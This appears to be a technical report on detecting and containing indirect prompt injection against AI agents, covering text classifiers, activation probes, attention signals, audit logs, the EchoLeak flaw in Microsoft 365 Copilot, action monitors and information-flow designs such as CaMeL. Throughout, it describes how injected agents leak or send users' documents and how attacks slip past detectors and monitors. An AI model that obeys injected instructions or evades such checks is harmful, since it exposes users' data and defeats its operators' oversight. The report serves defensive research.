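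A second method is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a tool result contains an injection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two such models the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score was the probability that the answer began with "yes" rather than "no". The model can compare the tool result with the user's request, but it also reads the attacker's text, which might influence it as well as the assistant.

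The third method, *known-answer detection*, relies on that weakness. The detector gives a language model $g$ an instruction $s$ to repeat a secret key $k$, a random string of letters, and to ignore the text that follows. It then adds the document $x$ being checked and raises an alert if the answer, $g(s + x)$, doesn't contain $k$. When the key is missing, an instruction in the document has probably kept the model from repeating it.

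An ordinary model sometimes repeats the key even when the document contains an injection. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to be easier to distract. They alternated between running a program that searches for injections the detector misses and training the detector not to repeat the key on those injections, while still repeating it on clean text.

The researchers tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, such as recognising spam and correcting grammar. It missed at most 7% of the injections from any known attack and raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model raised false alarms on up to 10% of the clean texts in a task. When the researchers instead asked the same model whether a text contained injected instructions, it wrongly flagged at least 89% of the clean texts in every task.

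DataSentinel works less well when the attacker wants the model to do its usual task but reach a different result. A spammer, for instance, may only need the model to answer "not spam", and the wording of a post might achieve that without any instruction. An applicant who raised a CV's score through wording alone would be just as hard to detect.

### False alarms among a million documents

One false alarm in 700 texts may be too many for a company whose assistants read, say, a million documents a day, ten of which contain injections.

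Real injections may be about this rare. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and, after a review of the matches, confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. The true rate is probably higher, because the search could find only injections that used those phrases. The rate in a company's mail may be higher or lower than on the web.

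If a share $p$ of documents contains injections, and the detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of harmless documents, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

With a detection rate of 90%, the detector finds nine of the ten injections. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on $f$:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
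|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, 10,000 alerts take more than 800 hours. The 109 alerts in the third row take about nine hours, which a small team could manage.

Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search came close to the false-alarm rate in the last row, with about nine false alarms per million pages. It matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 had no real injection. Many of these were harmless pages, such as tutorials and news articles, that quoted an injection. Nobody knows how many injections the search missed. In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a detector that used keywords and patterns found 3.5% of the injections. At that rate, the company would catch about one injection every three days.

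Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. By a common statistical rule, a detector that raises no false alarms on 1,500 harmless documents could still have a true rate of about 0.2%, or 2,000 false alerts a day in this example. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless documents without a false alarm. DataSentinel's one false alarm in 700 would mean about 1,400 a day, though this estimate is very rough.

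#### Checking twice

Companies can reduce false alerts by checking suspicious documents twice. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes defences in which a fast filter reads everything and passes what it flags to a slower, more expensive detector. If the filter flags 1% of harmless documents and the second detector wrongly confirms 1% of those, 0.01% of harmless documents cause a false alert.

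This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. That is probably too optimistic, because both may well flag the same harmless documents as injections.

The first filter saves a lot of computing. DataSentinel needs about 1.6 seconds per text on one graphics card, so checking a million documents would take about 18 days. Checking only the 10,000 that the filter flags would take less than five hours.

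### Tests on the text an agent reads

A popular detector can miss most attacks. In the tests in *PromptShield* (2025), the first version of Prompt Guard, a free classifier from Meta, caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs.

Liu tested 15 classifiers, including Prompt Guard 2 from Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit. The harmless texts were tool results from AgentDojo's simulated office tasks and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attacker, so every result was harmless. He then planted known attacks in the data, ran the calls again and labelled each result that had changed as injected.

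The third test, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. For each test, Liu set every detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts. This favours the detectors, because a company would have to choose its threshold before seeing the traffic.

| Detector | AgentDojo tasks blocked by false alarms, default threshold | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
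|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard scored 95.1% on BIPIA but would have given almost no protection on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless results. Because one false alarm stops a task, it would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. It gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a result that said only that a password had been updated.

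PIGuard's training data explains much of the difference. It included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, though not the attacks in Liu's main test. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. In the τ-bench test, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's text didn't help it detect that attack inside a tool result.

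Horizon-Labs's results are more encouraging. Liu searched parts of its training data and found none of the tested attacks, though he did find other instructions planted in documents and tool results. A company could probably get a useful detector by training one on documents like its own. However, Liu's results are for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and his harmless samples of 585 and 1,533 tool results are too small to test a rate of 0.01%.

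#### Differences between attacks

A detector that works for the mail assistant may not work for the recruitment software. One group of attacks in BIPIA changes how a model answers the user's own question, much as a hidden instruction in a CV changes a score. A small classifier called Sheltron caught 87% of these attacks, while one of Liu's two judges caught 1%. The judges' prompt was about actions, so a broader one might catch more, perhaps with more false alarms.

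Injections with instructions for an unrelated but harmless task were even harder to detect. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them, but no other detector caught more than 39%.

#### Harmless text that looks suspicious

Detection is harder at companies that regularly discuss AI security in their mail, because a classifier can mistake harmless text on the subject for an attack. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts on security and related subjects from public datasets, mostly real conversations with chatbots. One of their classifiers flagged 31.4% of these prompts as attacks, even though it scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

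Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, because many of the harmless prompts had scores close to 1. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples the researchers had written, but not on the public ones. These prompts are a deliberately hard test, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary office mail should be much lower.

The format of a text also affects its score. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool results, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. On τ-bench, its false-alarm rate was 85.6% when the label was "other" and 4.4% when it was "tool result", the correct label. Neither change altered the information in the harmless documents.

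### Signals from inside the model

A *probe* is a simple classifier used to find patterns in a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes for each token. A probe might show how the model has interpreted a message, which may not be clear from the message's wording alone.

#### Comparing activations before and after reading

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector called TaskTracker on this idea. When the worker asks for a summary of the morning's mail, TaskTracker records the activations at the last token of the request. It records them again after the model has also read the stranger's message, then subtracts:

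$$\Delta = \mathrm{Act}(\text{request} + \text{message}) - \mathrm{Act}(\text{request})$$

An ordinary message gives the model material for the summary, whereas an injection adds another task. A probe learns to tell apart the changes that each causes in the model's activations.

Abdelnabi and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen text with an injection a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. TaskTracker reached at least 0.99 on six models, although its training examples contained only harmless extra tasks. On a private test set with longer documents and subtler injections, its AUROC was 0.934, and training on similar data raised it to 0.989.

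A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still be useless. Suppose 1% of clean messages score higher than every attack, and all other clean messages score lower. The AUROC is 0.99, but the detector can't catch a single attack without flagging at least 1% of the clean messages. For the company with a million documents, that means 10,000 false alarms to catch even one attack.

TaskTracker's signal was about equally strong whether or not the model carried out the injected task, so it can show that the model has read an instruction but not that the model has obeyed it. Abdelnabi and colleagues treat any instruction from outside text as a violation, even a harmless one, which is a problem when a worker wants the assistant to do the tasks in a colleague's email. *PIShield* (2025), which describes another activation-based detector, warns of false positives when a document legitimately contains instructions.

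#### Following the model's attention

Each layer of a model has several *attention heads*, which separately compute how much weight to give each earlier token. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that some heads give less weight to the original instruction when the data contains an injection. The paper calls this the "distraction effect".

To find these heads, they compared 30 harmless sentences with versions that contained a simple injection. They kept the set $H$ of heads whose attention to the instruction $I$ clearly fell, and averaged that attention into a *focus score*:

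$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(l,h) \in H} \mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the instruction just before the model starts its answer. A low score triggers an alert. The model already computes these weights, so the method needs no second model. Hung and colleagues reported AUROC scores up to 10% higher than those of earlier detectors and found that the same heads worked on different datasets.

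The method did not work well on agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.97 on short prompts and 0.89 on attacks against a simulated email assistant, but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, barely better than guessing. AgentDojo's long tool results affected attention with or without an attack. In one model, about 42% of the heads gave the user's instruction more weight during an attack, the opposite of the pattern the method relies on.

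Kawasaki and Lee replaced the average with a classifier that weights every head. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on other AgentDojo examples, but no more than 0.65 after training on other datasets. Their AgentDojo set had only 51 examples, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Probes also score worse when tested on more varied data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 18 datasets, 11 of which are entirely malicious or entirely benign. A classifier can score well on such a collection just by recognising which dataset a text came from. According to Liu, scores fell when the test dataset was absent from training.

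#### What the probes had learned

Kale and Vishwanath found another shortcut in AgentDojo, where injections appear at predictable points in a conversation and make tool results longer. They trained a classifier on seven numbers describing conversation position and text length, without any information from the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to that of real probes.

The researchers compared each attack with harmless text at the same point in the same task to see what the probes had learned. They then added two kinds of harmless examples to the training data: text from the same point without an injection, and harmless notices in the attack's format. The table shows the median share of texts that the probes flagged in six open models.

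| What the model had just read | Usual training | With added harmless examples | With added examples, in a new application |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool result without an injection | 80% | 17% | 6% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 10% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 15% |
| The attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 58% |

The better training data removed most of the false alarms, but in familiar applications the probes still flagged a third of the harmless instructions addressed to people. Such instructions resemble Daniel's invitation to a team event, which an assistant answered without its user's permission. In a new application, the probes raised fewer false alarms but missed many more plain-text attacks.

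Kale and Vishwanath note that TaskTracker compares two readings of the same conversation, so position shouldn't mislead it in this way. But TaskTracker's tests used single requests with documents, not long tasks with many tool calls. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations, both normal for an agent.

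### Who can record activations

A company that runs an open model on its own computers can record the model's activations. A model's provider can also record them, and Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products. A company that uses a hosted model normally receives only the model's answer. At best, the provider also passes on a warning, which the company can log but can't check against the activations.

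*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) suggests a way to use probes without access to the agent's own model. The researchers had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, read the records of agents that used other models. A probe on the small model did about as well as probes on the agents' own models. A customer of a hosted service could use this method. But the probe measures how the small model reacts to the text, not how the agent's model reacted, so in practice it is another text detector.

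Recording internal signals can also take a lot of memory. In Kawasaki and Lee's test with 2,048 tokens, keeping the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, though they expect a more selective method would need less. Keeping only the activations took 2.2 gigabytes.

An operator may not need to store the activations. An investigator who has the full text and the same version of the model can run the text through it again and recompute them almost exactly. But if the operator has replaced the model, a probe trained on the old model may not work on the new one.

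### What theory says about filters

Better training data might make these detectors much more accurate. Two theoretical papers address whether any filter could be reliable in every case. Both are about filters against harmful content, where the user is usually the attacker, but they also apply to injections when a filter must predict what a text will make the model do.

#### Filters that judge meaning

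Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use Rice's theorem in *LLM Censorship*. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have it. Prompts and answers can contain programs, so no filter can always tell whether the program in a text is acceptable.

The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem with malware detection, which faces the same theoretical limit. Antivirus software is still useful because it doesn't need to be right about every possible program.

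The second result, which covers outputs of limited length, assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation a user asks for and that the filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a disguised version of a forbidden one. If the filter has to treat both versions alike, it must block every answer or none.

Current models can't carry out every such transformation reliably, although tools that run code help them. The result also doesn't cover inputs, such as the stranger's message. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures instead, including access controls and user monitoring. A filter can also check for fixed patterns or allow only answers from an approved list, but such a list would make a general assistant much less useful.

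#### Filters that are faster than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use *time-lock puzzles* to prove a result about inputs. These puzzles are a cryptographic method of hiding a message so that anyone can read it after a certain amount of computing, but not sooner.

They show that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. The harmful prompts contain a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

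The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers consider plausible, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also uses a model designed to solve the puzzles and follow the instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model may be contrived but argue that unlikely weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks.

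The theorem shows only that some model and some prompts would defeat a fast filter, so it can't be used to estimate how many future injections a classifier will miss. It also doesn't rule out probes on the model's activations, or a filter that uses as much computation as the model.

Attackers don't need such a model to get past defences. Published defences have performed much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against the fixed attacks used in most tests. Liu therefore treats his detection rates as upper limits, though his false-alarm rates don't depend on the attacker.

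### A score instead of an event

A score of 0.97 for the stranger's message means it resembles the injections in one detector's training data, but another detector might score the same message 0.02. Text classifiers and probes therefore flag attacks using a statistical estimate rather than a fixed property such as a Sysmon event's type.

Ordinary detection also uses statistics. The password rule needs a threshold too, but it counts failed sign-ins that are known to have happened, whereas an injection detector has to estimate whether an injection happened.

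Known-answer detection comes closest to recording a definite event, since the key is either in the answer or missing. But a missing key shows only that the document distracted a model that its developers had made easy to distract, and a harmless document could also do that.

A detector that reads only the message must also give the same score to identical orders from the worker and the stranger, however well it is trained. A judge that is given the worker's request has more information to use, and so does TaskTracker, which makes a comparison with that request.

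## Do an AI agent's actions reveal that it was injected?

A defender who can't recognise the stranger's message as an injection can still look at what the assistant does after reading it. An email the assistant sends is a definite event, unlike a detector's score, and the mail server logs its sender, recipient and time whether a person or a language model wrote it.

### The records an action leaves

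An agent acts only through other software. When it runs a program, the operating system starts a process. When it opens a document, a file server or cloud service handles the request. When it fetches a web page, it makes a network connection. ATT&CK has data components for these events, including Process Creation, File Access and Network Connection Creation, and many companies already have sensors that record them. The events have fixed fields, so a rule can, for example, check a recipient's address against a list.

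If the stranger's attack on the mail assistant succeeds, it leaves a record at every step, provided that the operator has turned on the relevant logs:

| Step | Record | Account in the record | What a supplier's honest request would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | Mail server's incoming log | The stranger, as sender | The same event with the supplier's address |
| The assistant reads it | Mailbox or AI audit log | The worker | The same event |
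| The assistant opens documents | File or cloud storage log | The worker | The same event for a different file |
| The model asks for an email with attachments | Tool-call log | The worker, or the assistant if it has its own identity | The same tool with different arguments |
| The software sends the email | Mail server's outgoing log | The worker | The same event with a different recipient |

The attack and the honest request differ only in who wrote, which files the assistant opened and where it sent them. A log that leaves out these details is nearly useless for detection. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) shows how much a tool call's arguments matter by scoring the same agent runs in two ways. Counting an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted gave a success rate of 21.7%. Checking the arguments as well gave 1.2%, so only about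 one in eighteen apparent successes was real. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out tool-call arguments.

### The confused deputy

The table also shows why access controls don't stop the attack. The stranger has no right to open the worker's documents, but the assistant does. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. Microsoft (2025) notes that indirect prompt injection relies on the application having the same access permissions as its user.

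An injected agent's logs show only authorised actions, as a persuaded employee's would, so no permission check fails. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that an attacker tricks into sending phishing links to the user's colleagues. These messages would pass the standard checks for forged mail because they come from the user's account.

An intruder with a stolen password has to sign in, perhaps from an unusual place, which leaves a record. The mail assistant is already signed in when the stranger's message arrives, so the attack produces no sign-in record.

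A good log can show that an agent, rather than the worker, took an action. According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit record has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. An analyst can use them to compare the agent's actions with its past behaviour. But the fields don't show whose request the agent was carrying out, which the analyst also needs to know.

Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by having the program check what the requester is allowed to do before it acts. That check depends on knowing who the requester is, which a language model can't reliably tell. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the assistant's tools, and to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do.

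### The NCSC's monitoring advice

David C's advice on monitoring, published by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is that a system's designers should first understand how an attacker might corrupt it, what the attacker would want, and what normal operation looks like. They can then decide what to log, which may include the model's input, output and tool use, and calls to other software.

For the mail assistant, a description of normal operation might cover the addresses it usually writes to, the folders it opens and the number of attachments it sends in a day. An email with six contracts attached, sent to a new address, would stand out, though less so for a sales department's assistant that writes to new people every day.

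The advice to watch for failed calls assumes that attackers need several attempts. Some evidence suggests that attempts can show up before any harm is done. *SecureGARD* (2026) traced 477 attacked runs of a defended agent on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks. In 38 runs the agent proposed an action that served the attacker, and in 26 it carried one out, but the attacker never achieved their goal. A defender with a log of those proposals would have had 38 warnings. The agent's defences probably helped stop the attacks, since they had changed at least one thing the agent read in 421 of the runs.

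Calls also fail for reasons unrelated to attacks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* describes a scoring method that wrongly counted ordinary environment errors and tasks the model couldn't do as failures caused by a defence. A security team that investigated every failed call would run into the same errors. Someone guessing passwords has to try them on the victim's system, but someone attacking a widely sold assistant may be able to refine the attack on their own copy, which would leave no failed attempts in the victim's logs.

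### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's mail and files to answer questions. The security company Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in early 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw from public information. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email along with internal documents and produce an answer that leaked internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

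#### What kind of flaw it was

Aim Security called the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company led the model to disclose data that the text's author had no right to see. This is a confused deputy problem. The flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711, uses older terms. In the copy published by GCVE (2025), Microsoft describes it as "Ai command injection", scores its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and assigns it to CWE-74, a general category for injection flaws. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists CWE-77, command injection, instead.

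Both categories concern software that fails to neutralise special elements, such as the punctuation that ends a surname early in SQL injection. The EchoLeak email needed no such punctuation to influence Copilot. Reddy and Gujral describe it as looking like normal business content, so special characters, which these categories would lead a defender to search for, were the wrong sign of this attack.

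#### Which records could have shown it

Nobody has published a victim's logs, and there may be none to publish. Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Microsoft's documentation and Reddy and Gujral's analysis still give a fair idea of what the logs would have contained:

- **The incoming mail log** would have shown a message from an outside sender with no malware attached.
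- **Copilot's injection flag** would probably have stayed off, because the attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier.
- **Copilot's list of accessed items** could have included both the outside email and the internal files.
- **The text of the answer** would have contained the outside address to which the data went.
- **The network log** would have shown a request to a Microsoft service, which the company had every reason to trust.

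The list of accessed items would have been especially useful to an investigator, because Copilot's answer didn't mention the email. But many harmless answers also draw on both outside mail and internal files. The answer's text would have been better evidence, but a rule that ran only on the audit log couldn't have searched it. In Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, the text comes from eDiscovery, a separate tool for legal and compliance investigations.

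The attack also involved no action that looked like theft. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the outgoing mail log would have had no record of the leak. A rule modelled on DET0899, which looks for a sensitive action by the user soon after an outsider's message, would have found the message but no such action. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, but they don't think monitoring outgoing traffic would have stopped the leak either. They recommend logging prompts, sources and outgoing traffic together, with privacy protections.

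#### What Microsoft fixed

Microsoft changed its own servers in May 2025 and published its advisory on June 11. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft changed Copilot to remove certain links and images from outside content, and reportedly also let companies restrict Copilot's use of outside communications.

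Microsoft's July 2025 account of its defences helps explain this choice. The company assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to block the known ways for data to get out. Ordinary code can block these with certainty, whereas Microsoft calls certain detection of indirect injection "an open research challenge". Such a fix removes one way of stealing data, but an injection may still be in a user's mail, with no more of a record than before.

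### Comparing actions with the user's request

A defender can also check whether an action fits what the user asked for. Researchers often test this on the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 user tasks across banking, travel, Slack workplace chat and a general office workspace, according to *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026). The benchmark measures *attack success*, the share of cases in which the agent carries out a task planted in a tool result, and *utility*, here the share of user tasks the agent completes.

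#### LlamaFirewall

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of guards for agents, which Meta uses in its own products. One is Prompt Guard 2, the text classifier that Liu tested. Another, AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to compare the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output with the objective in the user's first prompt. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, LlamaFirewall stops the agent if it departs from that objective. For the mail assistant, AlignmentCheck would have to judge whether sending contracts to a stranger is part of dealing with routine requests.

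*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) gives these results on AgentDojo:

| Guard | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (text) | 7.5% | – |
| AlignmentCheck (reasoning and actions) | 2.9% | – |
| Combined | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Checking the agent's behaviour stopped more attacks than checking the text it read. With the combined system, the agent completed about a tenth fewer tasks than without it. AlignmentCheck probably caused most of this drop, because Liu found that one version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.6% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results and the other flagged none.

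On a private dataset, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.5% of harmless cases. At that rate, a company whose assistants perform 10,000 harmless tasks a day would have about 250 of them stopped by mistake. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe the check as "still experimental".

These results are now old, and the attacks didn't adapt to the guards. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* reports that GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already resist AgentDojo's attacks well without a monitor, so a monitor can add little. But attack success is low partly because of the choice of attacks. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) used different attacks on AgentDojo tasks, and they succeeded 50.7% of the time against an undefended GPT-5.5. Its defence reduced attack success to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku combined, but only to 47.3% for Grok-4. Bhagwatkar,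 Kasa and colleagues (2025) reduced attack success to zero or nearly zero on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks with a simple defence between the agent and its tools. They took this partly as a sign that the benchmarks' attacks were too weak.

#### Tracing an action back to its source

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, compare actions with requests after an incident. An investigator starts with a suspicious event, such as the email with the worker's documents. AgentTracer then works in four steps:

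1. It finds the last user request before the event.
2. It uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which earlier result led to each tool call.
3. It checks whether the request permits each call's action, target and circumstances.
4. It follows the calls that don't fit backwards, and reports an injection if the trail starts with outside content.

AgentTracer was tested on the logs of 600 successful attacks hidden among 9,000 harmless tool calls. It detected 97% of the attacks and, in 94%, found the exact log line where the injected text had entered. In a smaller comparison, two general-purpose agents that read the same logs found the right line about 70% of the time. AgentTracer could therefore save an investigator a lot of work, but it was given the suspicious event in every case, so the test doesn't show how often it could have found that event in a day's logs.

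In another test, closer to that problem, Yao and colleagues ran the comparison on 394 steps from 100 runs without any injection, and it flagged 38 of them. Thirteen of those flags were mistakes, a false-alarm rate of 3.5% among the legitimate steps. In the other 25, the agent had departed from the user's request without an attacker's influence. For a defender looking for injections, all 38 would be false alarms, or nearly one step in ten.

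Requiring the trail to start with outside content removes only some of these alarms. The unwanted reply to Daniel's team invitation would probably still cause one, because its trail also starts with an email from outside the conversation.

AgentTracer also relies on the agent's reasoning. When the researchers linked events by their order instead of by the agent's reasoning, the detection rate fell from 98% to 78%. A company that uses a hosted model may not receive the full reasoning, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

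#### Vague requests

Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request can be no more precise than the request itself. *AutoDojo* (2026) classes only 18 of the 60 user tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, as fully specified. Another 30 leave details of the action open, and 12 leave the action itself open. The worker's order to deal with routine requests also leaves the action open. It permits the assistant to send a supplier a signed form, and a lenient judge could decide that it also permits sending the documents the stranger wants.

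Yao and colleagues handle this by adding knowledge of which supporting steps a task normally needs. When they instead asked a language model to compare each step directly with the user's request, the share of attacks traced to the right line fell from 91% to 64%. A company could also give the assistant narrower orders, such as never to send documents to a new address. Violations would then be much easier to detect, but the worker would have to handle every new supplier personally.

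#### The cost in useful work

A strict guard can achieve a low attack success rate by stopping the agent from working. *CT0* (2026) tested guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks on each:

| Guard | Successful attacks, out of 64 | Harmless tasks completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| First model-based guard | 4 | 13 |
| Second model-based guard | 2 | 22 |

The second guard stopped more attacks than the first and reduced the number of completed tasks by only one, so a large loss of useful work isn't inevitable. A third guard, which searched for fixed text patterns, stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. The numbers are small and the attacks were fixed, so the ranking might not hold elsewhere.

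Asking the user for approval also has drawbacks. Microsoft uses this method in Outlook, where Copilot can draft an email but the user has to approve and send it. The worker might well notice a draft addressed to a stranger with contracts attached. But in *AgentDyn* (2026), agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and completed far fewer tasks as a result. A worker who has to approve every email may also start approving them without reading them.

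### Attacks that actions don't reveal

Some injections change only what the model tells its user. Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud providers. Someone has manipulated the assistant, which strongly recommends one company, and people at the firm sign a contract worth millions through its normal process. The logs would contain some research and an answer, as they would if no one had manipulated the assistant.

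The mail assistant could do similar damage by leaving an important message out of its morning summary, which creates no event for a rule to match. The same is true of a manipulated score from the recruitment software. Yao and colleagues exclude attacks that don't lead to a tool call, because AgentTracer would have nothing to trace. A defender could still check the answer against its sources, for example by having somebody reread the CV, but that repeats the work the agent was supposed to save.

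Other attacks do cause an unusual action, but that action completes the harm. The worker can't recall documents from a stranger's mailbox, however quickly an alert arrives. To prevent the loss, the software has to check the tool call before carrying it out. Some agents allow this, such as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, which can pass each call and its arguments to a program that may allow, change or refuse it.

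However, thorough checks take time. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* recommends running the fast text classifier before each tool call and the slower AlignmentCheck afterwards, to avoid delaying the agent. That may be acceptable when the agent edits a file, since somebody can undo the change. But if the call emails documents, AlignmentCheck would raise its alert only after they had been sent. EchoLeak involved no tool call to block, and the first unusual network request carried the data out.

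## Can a system keep track of where each piece of text came from?

The stranger's message and the email it causes may both look harmless. But when the mail assistant's software fetches the message, it also gets the information that the message came from outside the company. Several research groups have built agents that keep this information attached to the text and use it to decide which actions to allow. The groups built these checks to prevent attacks, but the checks could also give defenders a new record to search.

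### Information-flow control

These agents use *information-flow control*, a security method from the 1970s. Every value carries a *label*, such as its origin or who may read it. A new value inherits the labels of everything used to produce it. Before the system takes an important action, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An *integrity* label marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label lists who may read it. If a value $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, its label is

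$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

where $\sqcup$, the *join*, combines the restrictions of both. A mixture of trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read $x$, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read $y$, only Ben and Cat may read $z$. An integrity label can also list everyone who could have written a value, and the join then merges the two lists. A summary of the worker's notes and the stranger's message would list both people, even though a model wrote the summary.

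Language models make this harder because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give the answer the combined labels of everything in the context. This is safe but crude, since one message from a stranger causes everything the model writes afterwards to be labeled untrusted.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models. Simon Willison had proposed such a division in 2023 under the name "dual LLM". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the newer system with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

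1. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the email's text.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only an answer in the format of an email address.
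4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and its permitted readers. Because the address came from the email, it is as untrusted as the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that requires a trusted recipient. If it doesn't recognise the address, it can ask the user.

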